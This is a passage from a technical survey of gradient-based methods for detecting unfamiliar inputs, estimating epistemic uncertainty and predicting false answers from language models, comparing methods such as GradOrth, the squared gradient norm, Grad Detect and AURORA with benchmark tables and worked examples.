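| Unfamiliar | (5, 0, 4) | 0.993 | 0.987 | 9 | 8.88 |

The network is slightly less confident about the unfamiliar image, so the maximum softmax probability ranks the two images correctly. GradNorm ranks them in the wrong order because of a feature that does not affect the prediction.

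The architecture and the details of training could affect how large such features become. A standard ResNet-18 has 512 features in its last layer, while a standard ResNet-20 has 64. Huang and colleagues also lowered the learning rate in three steps, whereas Zhang and colleagues lowered it gradually. No experiment here varied these factors one at a time, so it is unclear which matters.

Other results from the benchmark fit this explanation. A detector that measures the distance from an image's features to those of nearby training images reached an AUROC of 90.64 on the near sets and 92.96 on the far sets for CIFAR-10. The features of these networks therefore separate familiar from unfamiliar images, even though a score dominated by their size does not. ASH, a forward-only method that removes most of the activations, had the highest AUROC on the far sets for ImageNet (95.74) but reached only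 78.49 on the far sets for CIFAR-10, so methods without gradients can fail in a similar way. Measuring the AUROC of ‖h‖₁ alone on the benchmark's networks would test the explanation directly.

GradNorm outperformed the maximum softmax probability in a harder version of the ImageNet test, in which corrupted, restyled and newly collected photographs of known classes also count as familiar. GradNorm's AUROC fell to 62.70 on the near sets and 83.49 on the far sets, but that of the maximum softmax probability fell further, to 60.79 and 72.32. This may be because a blurred or restyled photograph makes a model spread its probability over a few similar classes, which lowers the maximum softmax probability but barely affects its output's distance from a uniform distribution.

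### GradOrth and the direction of the gradient

A norm records how long a gradient is and discards its direction. Behpour and colleagues argue that the full gradient contains noise and that the useful part lies along the directions that matter for familiar data. Their method, GradOrth, works as follows:

1. Run a small sample of familiar images through the network, ten per class for ImageNet, and collect their feature vectors.
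2. Use singular value decomposition to find the main directions of these vectors, keeping enough of them to retain 97% of the vectors' total squared length.
3. Compute the last-layer gradient for a new image and project it onto these directions.
4. Take the L2 norm of the projection, and flag the image if it is small.

Suppose the familiar features lie along the first of two axes, and two images have the feature vectors (4, 3) and (3, 4). Both vectors have an L1 norm of 7 and an L2 norm of 5, so no score based on feature size can distinguish them. Their projections onto the first axis have lengths of 4 and 3, so the second image looks less familiar.

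The table gives average AUROCs for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet and for DenseNets on the CIFAR datasets. ASH-S is a version of ASH.

| Score | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 81.99 | 92.46 | 74.36 |
| Energy | 86.17 | 94.57 | 81.19 |
| GradNorm | 87.34 | 93.04 | 88.76 |
| ASH-S | 95.12 | 96.61 | 90.02 |
| GradOrth | 95.90 | 96.99 | 92.82 |

GradOrth improved greatly on GradNorm. It led ASH-S by less than one point on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and by nearly three points on CIFAR-100. Behpour and colleagues report an average of 96.31 for GradOrth on ImageNet, but their figures for the four test sets average 95.90.

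GradOrth does not need a backward pass either. Behpour and colleagues apply it at the last layer, where the gradient is (p − t)hᵀ. If P is the matrix that projects onto the familiar directions, the projected gradient is (p − t)(Ph)ᵀ, and the score is

‖p − t‖₂ · ‖Ph‖₂

The relevant direction is therefore that of the feature vector h. GradOrth multiplies the length of the familiar part of h by a number computed from the output. The results support using the direction of the features, but they do not show that gradients contain information beyond the forward pass. The score still depends on the size of h, because doubling h while keeping the output the same would double the score.

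### Low-dimensional gradients

Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Low-Dimensional Gradient Helps Out-of-Distribution Detection*, provide a stronger test of direction, because they use gradients from the whole network. To avoid choosing a label, they differentiate −log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), the negative of the energy score above. Its gradient is an average of the gradients of all the logits, weighted by the model's probabilities:

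−Σₖ pₖ∇zₖ

Each image's gradient contains millions of numbers, too many for distances between images to be informative. Wu and colleagues reduce them by projecting each gradient onto a small set of directions. These can be found by principal component analysis, which picks the directions along which the training gradients vary most, or by averaging the gradients of each class, which takes less computation. On CIFAR-10, 200 principal components reproduced test gradients with a relative error of 0.08, while the ten class averages had an error of 0.68. For ImageNet they used the class averages, which give 1,000 numbers per image.

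They treat these numbers as features and apply existing detectors to them, including the maximum softmax probability, the energy score and ReAct, which caps unusually large activations. Detectors that need class scores get them from a small linear classifier trained on the reduced gradients.

The table compares the best detector using ordinary features with the best using gradients, for four networks trained on ImageNet. It gives FPR95 averaged over the four usual test sets, and averaged again without Places.

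| Network | Features | Gradients | Features, without Places | Gradients, without Places |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 30.70 | 23.03 | 29.77 | 30.70 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 50.11 | 43.16 | 46.49 | 39.66 |
| DenseNet-121 | 43.47 | 37.96 | 40.39 | 38.85 |
| Vision transformer | 29.17 | 23.75 | 23.77 | 19.33 |

The gain on ResNet-50 comes entirely from Places, where the best gradient detector had an FPR95 of 0.00 and an AUROC of 100. Wu and colleagues infer from this that ImageNet and Places differ greatly in gradient space. But the same detector wrongly accepted 45% of the images in SUN, which contains similar scenes, while ReAct on ordinary features accepted 24%. On the other three networks, the best gradient detector accepted between 35% and 54% of the Places images. The perfect result, found on only one network and one dataset, could reflect some technical difference between the image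 files and needs an independent check.

On the other networks, the gradients still led by 1.5 to 6.8 points without Places. Some of this lead may come from the added classifier, which Wu and colleagues trained on 50,000 labelled images, but the feature-based detectors did not get this training. The comparison also uses features only from near the end of the network, but gradients from all layers. Training the same classifier on activations from several layers would show how much the backward pass contributes.

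On CIFAR-10, the gradients' advantage was much smaller for most networks. With a ResNet-18, the reduced gradients had an AUROC of 96.33, compared with 96.31 for the Mahalanobis distance computed from ordinary features. When the unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-100, which is harder to tell apart from CIFAR-10, the gradients reached 91.54, compared with 91.15 for the best feature-based detector.

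## The squared gradient norm as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty

A gradient norm can be derived from Bayesian statistics as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. This derivation is a stronger argument for the norm than the intuitions behind the scores for unfamiliar images, because readers can see what each step assumes.

### From uncertain weights to an uncertain prediction

Training produces one setting of the weights, θ*. A posterior distribution assigns every possible setting a probability based on how well it fits the training data and how plausible it was before seeing that data. Epistemic uncertainty is how much the prediction varies across settings drawn from this distribution.

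Nobody can compute a large network's predictions under all these settings. *Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (2026) calls even drawing samples from a language model's posterior infeasible, and relies on small "draft" models instead. A gradient offers another shortcut. Let p(θ) be the probability that the network gives to some answer, and let g be the gradient of this probability with respect to the weights, computed at θ*. For settings close to θ*,

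p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

The right-hand side is a linear function of the weights. If the weights have covariance matrix Σ, its variance is

Var[p] ≈ gᵀΣg

Statisticians call this the delta method. If a model has a single weight with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the slope of the probability with respect to that weight is 0.2, then the standard deviation of the probability is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.

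The last step assumes that all the weights vary equally and independently, so that Σ = σ²I, where I is the identity matrix. The variance is then σ²‖g‖². Since σ² is the same for every input, ranking inputs by ‖g‖² ranks them by estimated epistemic uncertainty. The derivation also determines most of the choices that other gradient scores leave open, since it uses the gradient of a probability instead of a loss, includes all the weights, and results in the squared L2 norm.

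Grünefeld and colleagues pair this estimate with a second one, p(1 − p), for aleatoric uncertainty. The two are related by an exact formula for the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, where p̄ is the average prediction over the posterior and E[·] is an average over it:

p̄(1 − p̄) = E[p(1 − p)] + Var[p]

The left side is the total uncertainty, the first term on the right is aleatoric and the second is epistemic. If two equally plausible settings give probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, the total is 0.25, of which 0.0475 is aleatoric and 0.2025 epistemic. The derivation by Grünefeld and colleagues assumes that the trained network's output equals the average prediction, which makes p(1 − p) the total uncertainty and not only the aleatoric part. It takes only a forward pass to compute, so it is the natural baseline for ‖g‖².

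### Laplace's covariance and the training data

The Laplace approximation estimates Σ instead of assuming it. It replaces the posterior with a Gaussian centred on θ* with covariance H⁻¹, where H is the Hessian of the negative log-posterior. H measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from θ*, so a weight has a small variance if changing it slightly would make the fit much worse.

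Suppose a network has two weights and H is diagonal, with entries of 101 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The training data constrain the first weight tightly and the second hardly at all. An input with g = (0.3, 0) has a variance of 0.09/101, or about 0.0009, while one with g = (0, 0.3) has a variance of 0.09, about a hundred times as much. The squared gradient norm is 0.09 for both inputs.

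Researchers often approximate H with the Fisher information matrix, which is built from products of the training examples' gradients, so H tends to be large in the directions of those gradients. An input that resembles the training data is likely to have a gradient along these well-constrained directions. Multiplying by H⁻¹ shrinks such a gradient, and the identity assumption loses this effect.

The Laplace approximation needs the training data because H is a sum over training examples. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) explains that the log-likelihood of a dataset is the sum of the log-likelihoods of its examples, so the Fisher matrix is also a sum over examples. People who download a language model rarely have its training text. H is also too large to store in full. For a model with 7 billion weights, it would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries,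 so in practice researchers keep only its diagonal, some of its blocks, or the part for the last layer.

Grünefeld and colleagues argue that estimating H from other data can be worse than simply using the identity matrix. They trained small classifiers on three symmetrical problems, where the uncertainty should have been about the same in the upper and lower halves of the plane, and computed H from the training points in only one half. On a problem with concentric rings, the ratio of average uncertainty in the upper half to that in the lower half was 1.06 with the identity matrix, 0.05 with H from the upper half and 19.10 with H from the lower half. The identity matrix gave a less even result on a second problem, with a ratio of 1.45, compared with 0.62 with H from the upper half and 4.39 with H from the lower half.

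Grünefeld and colleagues then fine-tuned a small language model, DistilBERT, to sort newsgroup posts into 20 categories. They compared uncertainty estimates for its last layer with a reference estimate based on posts from all the topic groups. Using the identity matrix in place of H gave a rank correlation of 0.979 with the reference. Estimating H from a single group of topics, such as science or computers, gave correlations between 0.920 and 0.962, and estimating it from a representative sample gave 0.984. The identity matrix therefore worked better here than unrepresentative data, but every version preserved most of the ranking.

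### The case for the identity matrix

Studies of large networks find that H has high curvature in a few directions and almost none in the rest. To invert such a matrix, researchers add a constant, the damping term, to the curvature in every direction. This makes the inverse close to a multiple of the identity matrix in most directions. With damping of 0.1, for example, directions with curvatures of 0.001 and 0.0001 have variances of 9.90 and 9.99. Grünefeld and colleagues add that most language models are trained with weight decay, which corresponds to assuming equal variances before seeing any data.

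The identity matrix is a poor approximation in the few directions with high curvature. In the same example, a direction with a curvature of 1,000 has a variance of 0.001, about 10,000 times less than the others. If a gradient lies mostly along such directions, the identity matrix greatly overstates the uncertainty, however many other directions there are. Whether this happens depends on where the gradients point, which can't be determined from the distribution of curvatures alone.

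Other methods keep more of the covariance. In *General Uncertainty Estimation with Delta Variances* (2025), Schmitt, Shawe-Taylor and van Hasselt study a family of delta-method estimates that also require one gradient computation. They report competitive results on a weather simulator that includes a neural network. In *Tracing sources of epistemic uncertainty in deep learning predictions* (2026), Nodet and George use approximate Fisher matrices to trace a prediction's variance to noisy labels or to a local shortage of training data, two sources that the gradient norm alone cannot distinguish.

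### Wang and Ji's refinements

Wang and Ji (2024), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification For Pre-trained Neural Networks*, also want an estimate that needs neither training data nor changes to the model. They argue that with unlimited data, adding small, independent noise of equal variance to the trained weights reproduces the posterior. Their proof, in the supplementary material, uses a theorem that the posterior approaches a Gaussian whose covariance is the inverse Fisher matrix divided by the number of examples. As data accumulate, this Gaussian narrows but keeps its shape, so a weight with four times the variance of another continues to have four times the variance. The theorem therefore supports the Laplace covariance and gives no reason to replace it with the identity.

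Wang and Ji acknowledge that their assumptions are hard to meet. Their bound for finite data implies good convergence when the number of examples is much larger than the square of the number of weights. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so meeting this condition would take far more than 10¹⁴ images, while CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images.

They also claim that, with enough data, the gradient of the output is zero for familiar inputs. This cannot hold for ambiguous inputs. In a two-class network with a bias in its last layer, the derivative of the predicted probability p with respect to that bias is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p = 0.5. If both classes are equally likely for an input, more data will remove the epistemic uncertainty but leave this derivative unchanged. The full formula corrects for this because Σ shrinks as data is added, but ‖g‖² leaves out Σ, so the estimate includes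 aleatoric uncertainty.

The method itself makes three changes to earlier gradient scores. The first concerns how to combine the gradients for the C classes. ExGrad weights each norm by the class's probability, whereas Wang and Ji use the square root of the probability and square the norm:

score = Σₖ √pₖ · ‖∇ log pₖ‖₂²

The square root gives a class with a probability of 0.01 a weight of 0.1, so unlikely classes count for more when the prediction is confident. This is a practical adjustment, as the theory suggests weighting each class by its probability. For small, independent noise of equal variance σ² in the model's parameters, the expected divergence between the original and perturbed predictions is, to leading order, ½σ² Σₖ pₖ‖∇ log pₖ‖₂².

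The second change multiplies the gradient norm of layer l by exp(λl), so later layers count more. With λ = 0.3, a layer's norm gets about 20 times the weight of the norm ten layers earlier. The third change averages the gradients over slightly noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does for saliency maps.

Wang and Ji tested the result on eight pairs of familiar and unfamiliar image datasets. The table gives AUROCs in percent for six of the pairs.

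| Familiar → unfamiliar | Entropy | ExGrad | Laplace | Wang and Ji |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | 98.04 | 98.11 | 97.95 | 98.78 |
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 88.86 | 88.87 | 91.86 | 92.32 |
| CIFAR-10 → LSUN | 89.84 | 88.23 | 86.81 | 91.11 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-100 | 89.09 | 88.25 | 88.77 | 90.37 |
| CIFAR-100 → SVHN | 53.38 | 79.99 | 80.09 | 88.06 |
| CIFAR-100 → LSUN | 42.28 | 76.93 | 76.50 | 79.11 |

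Outside CIFAR-100, the lead over entropy was between 0.5 and 3.5 points. On CIFAR-100 it was more than 34 points, because entropy performed close to or below chance. The network in this test may have been unusual, since the maximum softmax probability, a measure similar to entropy, had AUROCs of 78 to 80 on CIFAR-100 in the standard benchmark.

The paper also reports an AUROC of 10.67 for GradNorm on CIFAR-100 and SVHN. GradNorm assigns high values to familiar images, but Wang and Ji treated high values as a sign of uncertainty. With the sign corrected, the AUROC is 89.33, slightly better than their own method's. Much of the other improvement they report over GradNorm also disappears when the sign is corrected.

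Each of the three changes helped in tests that added them one by one. On CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the AUROC rose from 79.99 for ExGrad to 81.43 with the new class weights, then to 87.32 with the layer weights and 88.06 with the noisy copies. In a test on SVHN and CIFAR-10, using the last layer alone was worse than using all layers equally (88.21 against 90.22), which is some evidence that the backward pass adds information.

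Wang and Ji separately tested error detection by ranking predictions by uncertainty and measuring how well the ranking put correct ones first. Averaged over four datasets, their method scored 0.904 and entropy scored 0.902, a difference smaller than the variation between runs on three of the four datasets. On CIFAR-100, entropy was slightly better at finding errors (0.863 against 0.858), although it was useless for finding unfamiliar images.

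In a third test, they chose the images with the highest uncertainty to label next. Average accuracy was 48.83%, compared with 47.69% for the best competing method. Most of the gain came from MNIST, and the listed competitors don't include random selection.

### Comparison with sampled weights

A score can detect unfamiliar images well without measuring epistemic uncertainty, so Grünefeld and colleagues compared ‖g‖² directly with the variance over the posterior. They estimated this variance with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which draws many weight settings in proportion to their posterior probability. MCMC is feasible only for small networks, so they used problems with one or two input variables. The table gives rank correlations with the MCMC variance, where 1 means the same ordering of inputs.

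| Problem | Squared gradient norm | Laplace |
|---|---|---|
| Two classes, straight boundary | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Two classes, opposite corners (XOR) | 0.68 | 0.70 |
| Two classes, concentric rings | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Regression, linear | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Regression, nonlinear | 0.81 | 0.97 |

On three problems with more than two classes, the norm reached 0.91 to 0.97.

The identity assumption did little harm in classification, where Laplace was hardly better than the squared gradient norm, even on the rings. The errors there must come from something both methods share, such as the linear expansion. The assumption mattered in nonlinear regression, where the largest curvature in H was about 15,000 times the smallest, compared with about 3 times in the linear problem.

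In a two-class network with logit z, the gradient is g = p(1 − p)∇z, so both scores contain the factor p²(1 − p)², which helps explain the difference. This factor varies widely between inputs and can dominate the ranking. Regression has no such factor, so the covariance has more influence there. Because the factor depends only on the output p, part of the agreement with MCMC in classification may come from the output alone. Laplace contains the same factor, so it cannot serve as a control. Correlating p(1 − p) with the MCMC variance would show how much ∇z contributes.

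Grünefeld and colleagues also varied the size of the network on the rings problem. The rank correlation was 0.97 with 12 parameters, 0.68 with 1,284, 0.82 with 4,612, 0.66 with 17,412 and 0.87 with about a million. In their interpretation, the correlation dips at medium sizes and then recovers. They expect the approximation to improve further in language models, which have thousands of times more parameters.

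To test larger networks, the paper replaced MCMC with mean-field variational inference, which fits a Gaussian with a separate variance for each weight. The rank correlation stayed at 0.96 or above for networks of up to 67 million parameters. But mean-field inference assumes independent weights, as the identity matrix does, so agreement with it is a weaker test. The ordinary correlation recovered from 0.64 to 0.79 at about 270,000 parameters and then fell to 0.70 at the largest size, so not every measure improved steadily with scale.

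### Predicting whether a language model's answer is correct

For the practical test, Grünefeld and colleagues used four language models: Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.2 3B, OLMo 1B and Phi-4. The models answered questions from TriviaQA, which tests recall of facts, and TruthfulQA, which targets popular misconceptions. Another language model judged whether each answer matched a reference answer.

The comparison includes three baselines. Naive entropy measures the spread of probability over ten sampled answers, and semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning. P(True) prompts the model with its own answer and the question of whether it is true. A logistic regression trained on each score predicts whether the answer is correct. The table gives the average AUROC and the standard deviation.

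| Score | TriviaQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.69 ± 0.06 | 0.55 ± 0.06 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.55 ± 0.03 | 0.54 ± 0.08 |
| Naive entropy | 0.52 ± 0.04 | 0.51 ± 0.08 |
| Aleatoric, p(1 − p) | 0.60 ± 0.04 | 0.60 ± 0.09 |
| Epistemic, squared gradient norm | 0.52 ± 0.07 | 0.55 ± 0.07 |
| Epistemic and aleatoric combined | 0.61 ± 0.05 | 0.63 ± 0.08 |

On TriviaQA, the gradient norm performed close to chance and P(True) was clearly best. On TruthfulQA, the combined score had the highest average. Grünefeld and colleagues suggest that a model asked to judge its own answer repeats the misconception that produced it, while conflict between the popular and the truthful answer makes the prediction more sensitive to the weights.

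Most of the combined score's performance came from p(1 − p), which needs no gradient. Adding the gradient norm raised the AUROC by 0.027 on TruthfulQA (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.054) and by 0.006 on TriviaQA, where the interval includes zero. The gain on TruthfulQA came from Phi-4, where the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.69, and OLMo, where it rose from 0.51 to 0.57. It fell slightly for the other two models, both Llama.

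The weak results for the two entropies also make the comparison harder to interpret. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) tested 16 uncertainty scores, none based on gradients, on five larger or newer models. They rejected the most uncertain answers first and measured how much the rest improved, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For factual questions with a single correct answer, semantic entropy scored 0.589 and the probability of the answer alone scored 0.580. Output scores can therefore help detect factual errors, so their near-chance results on TriviaQA may depend on the models or the set-up.

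Every score in that study performed worse when the questions had several correct answers. Performance fell to 0.417 for the probability of the answer, and from 0.611 to 0.262 for the confidence that models stated in words. This fits the pattern on TruthfulQA, where P(True) lost its lead. Running the gradient norm on the same questions would show whether its performance drops less when many answers are acceptable.

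The norm's clearest advantage is speed. It needs one backward pass over the finished answer, which took 0.06 to 0.15 seconds, while the three baselines took 3 to 11 seconds because they sample additional answers. Grünefeld and colleagues report a speed-up of 46 to 107 times. The norm has no speed advantage over p(1 − p), which needs no backward pass.

The relation between the norm and correctness did not carry over from one model to another. Grünefeld and colleagues trained the logistic regression on three models and tested it on the fourth. The average AUROC was 0.48 on TruthfulQA and 0.44 on TriviaQA, and dividing the norm by the squared size of the weights did not help. On TruthfulQA, the AUROC for Phi-4 was 0.37, compared with 0.63 when the regression was trained on Phi-4 itself. These two values sum to 1 because a regression with a single input can only keep or reverse a ranking, and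 training on the other models reversed the ranking that worked for Phi-4.

An uncertainty estimate should not need labelled answers to determine whether high or low values mean "uncertain". *Entropy-Gradient Inversion* (2026) reports that the size of gradients in the attention layers correlates negatively with the entropy of the output in models trained for reasoning, but not in base models or models tuned for safety.

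### Why confident errors have small gradients

A formula for the last layer explains why the norm misses confident errors. It does not appear in the paper by Grünefeld and colleagues, but it follows from the softmax. The derivative of the answer's probability p with respect to its own logit is p(1 − p). With respect to another logit it is −p times that class's probability. The other classes' probabilities sum to 1 − p, so the absolute derivatives sum to 2p(1 − p). The features contribute a factor of ‖h‖₁, as they do for the loss gradient, so

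‖g‖₁ = 2p(1 − p)‖h‖₁

The derivation requires the squared L2 norm, which shrinks even faster. With two classes, it equals 2p²(1 − p)²‖h‖₂², and with more classes, it lies between half that value and the full value.

| Probability of the answer | Factor in the L1 norm | Factor in the squared L2 norm, two classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.125 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.016 |
| 0.99 | 0.020 | 0.00020 |
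| 0.999 | 0.0020 | 0.0000020 |

The squared norm falls by a factor of more than 600 as the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.99. As with the loss gradient for the predicted label, this happens whether the model is right or wrong. Backpropagation to earlier layers starts from the same small derivatives.

The factor is also symmetrical around 0.5, so an answer with a probability of 0.1 has the same value as one with 0.9. A larger norm goes with a more probable answer below 0.5 and a less probable one above it. This could be one reason the direction differs between language models, if some give most of their answers probabilities below 0.5 and others above. The symmetry would also affect p(1 − p). On Llama 3.2, the combined score fell from 0.68 to 0.33 on TruthfulQA when the regression was fitted on the other three models.

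### Poor estimates and shared mistakes

When a wrong answer has a small norm, the norm may have underestimated the epistemic uncertainty, or the uncertainty may really be low.

As an example of an underestimate, suppose three equally plausible weight settings give an answer logits of 12, 6 and 0 relative to its only competitor. The probabilities are 0.99999, 0.998 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.24. If training produced the middle setting, the delta method multiplies the slope there, 0.0025, by the standard deviation of the logit, 4.9, and gets 0.012. This estimate is about 19 times too small, even with the exact variance of the logit, because the softmax is nearly flat at the middle setting but much steeper at the setting with a logit of 0.

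In the other case, a falsehood appears so often in the training data that every plausible setting gives the false answer a probability near 0.99. The settings agree, so epistemic uncertainty is low, and a perfect estimate of it would also be low. By the formula for the total variance, Var[p] cannot exceed p̄(1 − p̄), which is 0.0099 when the average probability is 0.99. More samples from the posterior would not expose this kind of error.

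Grünefeld and colleagues favour the second explanation for TriviaQA, where a model may have memorised a wrong fact as firmly as a right one. Their experiments cannot confirm it, because none compares the norm with both errors and a reference for epistemic uncertainty. The MCMC comparisons include only the reference, and the question-answering tests include only the errors. One could test how well the sampled variance and the norm each detect wrong predictions on a network small enough for MCMC. If only the sampled variance did well, the problem would be the norm's quality as an estimate.

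The answer also depends on how epistemic uncertainty is defined. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, point out that uncertainty defined as a spread has no ground truth, whereas confidence in being correct can be checked against the right answer. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) defines epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the model and an ideal one with complete knowledge. Under this definition, epistemic uncertainty is high when all plausible weight settings agree on a falsehood. This is closer to what a user wants to know, but the delta method does not estimate it, because the spread among models trained on the same data does not reveal a mistake they all share.

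Some newer methods try to detect confident errors by supplementing the norm with other information. *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (2026) adds noise to the input embeddings before computing the gradient, on the theory that the loss curves more sharply around a "stubborn" error than around a known fact. The noise can move the model out of a saturated region, as the blurred image does in GraN. Others, such as *Grad Detect* (2026), train a detector on gradients from many layers, using answers labelled as correct or wrong.

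## Gradient-based detection of false answers from language models

Language models often give fluent, confident answers that are false, known as hallucinations. Gradient size alone is little help in detecting them, since the squared norm did little better than chance on both TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. Other methods take many measurements of each answer's gradient and train a classifier on answers labelled true or false. The classifier learns which patterns go with errors, so nobody has to decide in advance whether a large gradient indicates an error. But it will use any difference between the true and false answers, including differences unrelated to truth.

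### How Grad Detect works

*Grad Detect*, a 2026 workshop paper by Kamat, Blake and Werness of Amazon, uses the direction of the gradient and ignores its size. The method works as follows:

1. Give the model a question, followed by a fixed response, either "Sure" or "Unfortunately", in place of an answer.
2. Compute the loss of the fixed response and backpropagate it. In every layer, keep the gradient for one weight matrix, the last one in the layer's MLP.
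3. Do this for a set of reference questions that the model has also answered normally. Sort them by whether the model's own answer was correct, incorrect or a refusal, and average the gradients in each group, layer by layer.
4. For a new question, compute the cosine similarity between its gradient and each group's average at every layer. This is 1 if the two point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.
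5. Feed these similarities to a small transformer trained to predict the group.

Suppose that in one layer the average gradient is (0.8, 0.6) for correctly answered questions and (0, 1) for incorrectly answered ones. A new gradient of (3, 4) has cosine similarities of 0.96 and 0.80 with these averages, as would a gradient of (300, 400). For a model with 32 layers, the method reduces billions of gradient entries to 96 similarities.

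Kamat and colleagues tested eleven models with 1 to 12 billion parameters on four sets of questions, including PopQA, which covers little-known people and things, and SciQ, which consists of science exam questions. Another language model judged the answers. The researchers used equal numbers of correct and false answers, so guessing would be right half the time. The table gives the range across the eleven models.

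| Dataset | AUROC, correct or incorrect | Accuracy, correct or incorrect | Accuracy, answered or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81–0.86 | 73.2–77.8% | 96.2–99.5% |
| SciQ | 0.78–0.84 | 71.3–75.9% | 95.8–99.3% |
| PopQA | 0.80–0.86 | 73.0–77.5% | 95.2–99.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 0.80–0.86 | 72.9–77.4% | 94.4–98.7% |

The method predicts refusals almost perfectly, but a simpler score might too. "Unfortunately" is a typical first word of a refusal, and the loss on that word, available from a forward pass, already measures how likely the model is to start with it. Kamat and colleagues report baselines only for separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

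On that task, with TriviaQA, the method's AUROC was 0.07 to 0.08 higher than that of the maximum softmax probability on every model, and 0.05 to 0.07 higher than that of semantic entropy, which needs ten sampled answers. The paper's text gives an accuracy lead of 10 to 12 points over semantic entropy, but its table shows 3 to 6. Kamat and colleagues describe how they divided the questions into reference and training sets but don't report how many they kept for testing, so the precision of these figures is hard to judge.

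### Predicting an error before the answer exists

Grad Detect computes its gradient from the question and a fixed word, and uses the model's actual answer only to produce training labels. If a model answered the same question five times and was right twice, all five answers would get the same score. The method therefore predicts whether the model is likely to answer a question correctly, and it could do so by detecting which questions are hard.

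Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, made the same kind of prediction without gradients. They recorded a model's activations at the last word of each question, before it had produced any of its answer. They averaged the activations for questions the model went on to answer correctly, did the same for those it got wrong, and drew a line from the second average to the first. A new question's score is its position along this line. In symbols, with averages μ₁ and μ₀ and their midpoint μ,

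score = (h − μ)ᵀ(μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖₂

where h here stands for the activations of a chosen middle or later layer. This is a linear probe, a simple test of whether activations contain some piece of information. As a control, the researchers trained a classifier that saw only the text of the question, encoded by a separate model. It had no access to the activations of the model whose answers it predicted.

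They trained both of them on TriviaQA and tested them on other kinds of questions as well. The table gives the range of AUROCs across six models.

| Tested on | Question text alone | Activations |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.76–0.85 | 0.73–0.83 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.58–0.72 | 0.68–0.83 |
| Countries of cities | 0.66–0.71 | 0.73–0.88 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.34–0.53 | 0.78–0.86 |
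| Olympic medals | 0.57–0.64 | 0.59–0.77 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

On TriviaQA, the classifier that used only the text reached 0.85 for one model, close to the best results for Grad Detect. For Qwen2.5-7B, which both studies tested, the text-only classifier reached 0.81, the activation probe 0.76 and Grad Detect 0.86. The studies used different prompts and ways of judging answers, so the 0.05 gap between Grad Detect and the text-only classifier is only a rough indication of what the gradients add.

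The text classifier and the probe performed differently only on new kinds of question. The classifier had evidently learned to recognize hard trivia questions, which helped little with questions about cities and was misleading for arithmetic. The probe still worked on factual questions and arithmetic, though it was close to chance on word problems. Kamat and colleagues trained and tested within each dataset and don't report testing on new kinds of question. They argue that their signal is general because results were similar on four datasets, but each dataset's classifier could have learned different signs of difficulty.

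Their comparison includes one probe, a small network trained on activations from the last layer. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.69 to 0.77, compared with 0.81 to 0.86 for Grad Detect. The probe was a weak baseline, with a lower AUROC than the maximum softmax probability on all eleven models, although the paper's text describes it as better than every method based on outputs. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that the best layer to probe usually lies between the middle of the network and the end.

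A fairer comparison would give the same classifier activations from every layer, because gradients already contain activations. At a single position in the text, the gradient of a weight matrix is δaᵀ, an error signal times an activation, so the cosine similarity of two such gradients is also a product:

cos(δ₁a₁ᵀ, δ₂a₂ᵀ) = cos(δ₁, δ₂) · cos(a₁, a₂)

If two questions have activations with a similarity of 0.9 and error signals with a similarity of 0.8, their gradients have a similarity of 0.72, the product of the two. This product is not exact for Grad Detect, because real gradients are sums over many positions and the method compares them with averages. Even so, gradient similarities could separate easy questions from hard ones through the activations alone.

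### Whether the signal lies in the last five layers

Kamat and colleagues state that the last five layers hold over 97% of the signal. Their own test gives a different picture. They retrained the classifier with similarities from only some of the layers and measured its accuracy on TriviaQA:

| Layers used | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Falcon3-10B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 75.0% | 77.4% | 77.8% |
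| Last five | 74.2% | 76.1% | 76.8% |
| First five | 72.8% | 75.3% | 75.6% |

The last five layers alone keep about 98 to 99% of the full accuracy, and the first five alone keep 97%, so the two groups must hold mostly the same signal. These percentages overstate how much of the signal is kept, because guessing would already be right 50% of the time. Counting only accuracy above 50%, Gemma-3-12B keeps 96% with the last five layers and 92% with the first five.

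The gradients in the first five layers depend on the whole network, because the error signal reaches those layers only after passing back through all the others. The result for these layers therefore doesn't show that the information arises early. A user can still ignore the gradients from most layers and lose only about one point of accuracy.

### AURORA and the hypothetical update

In *AURORA*, Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2026) compute the gradient from the answer itself. The gradient shows how one training step on a given question and answer would change the model's weights. They expected a false answer to change the weights in a more lopsided way, because it conflicts with what the model has learned.

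The gradient for every weight in a large model would be unwieldy, so they use LoRA, a technique for cheap fine-tuning. LoRA freezes each weight matrix W₀ and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A, so that only these need training. A starts with random values and B with zeros. After a backward pass from the loss of the answer, the approximate change in the full matrix is

δW = (∇_B L)A + B(∇_A L)

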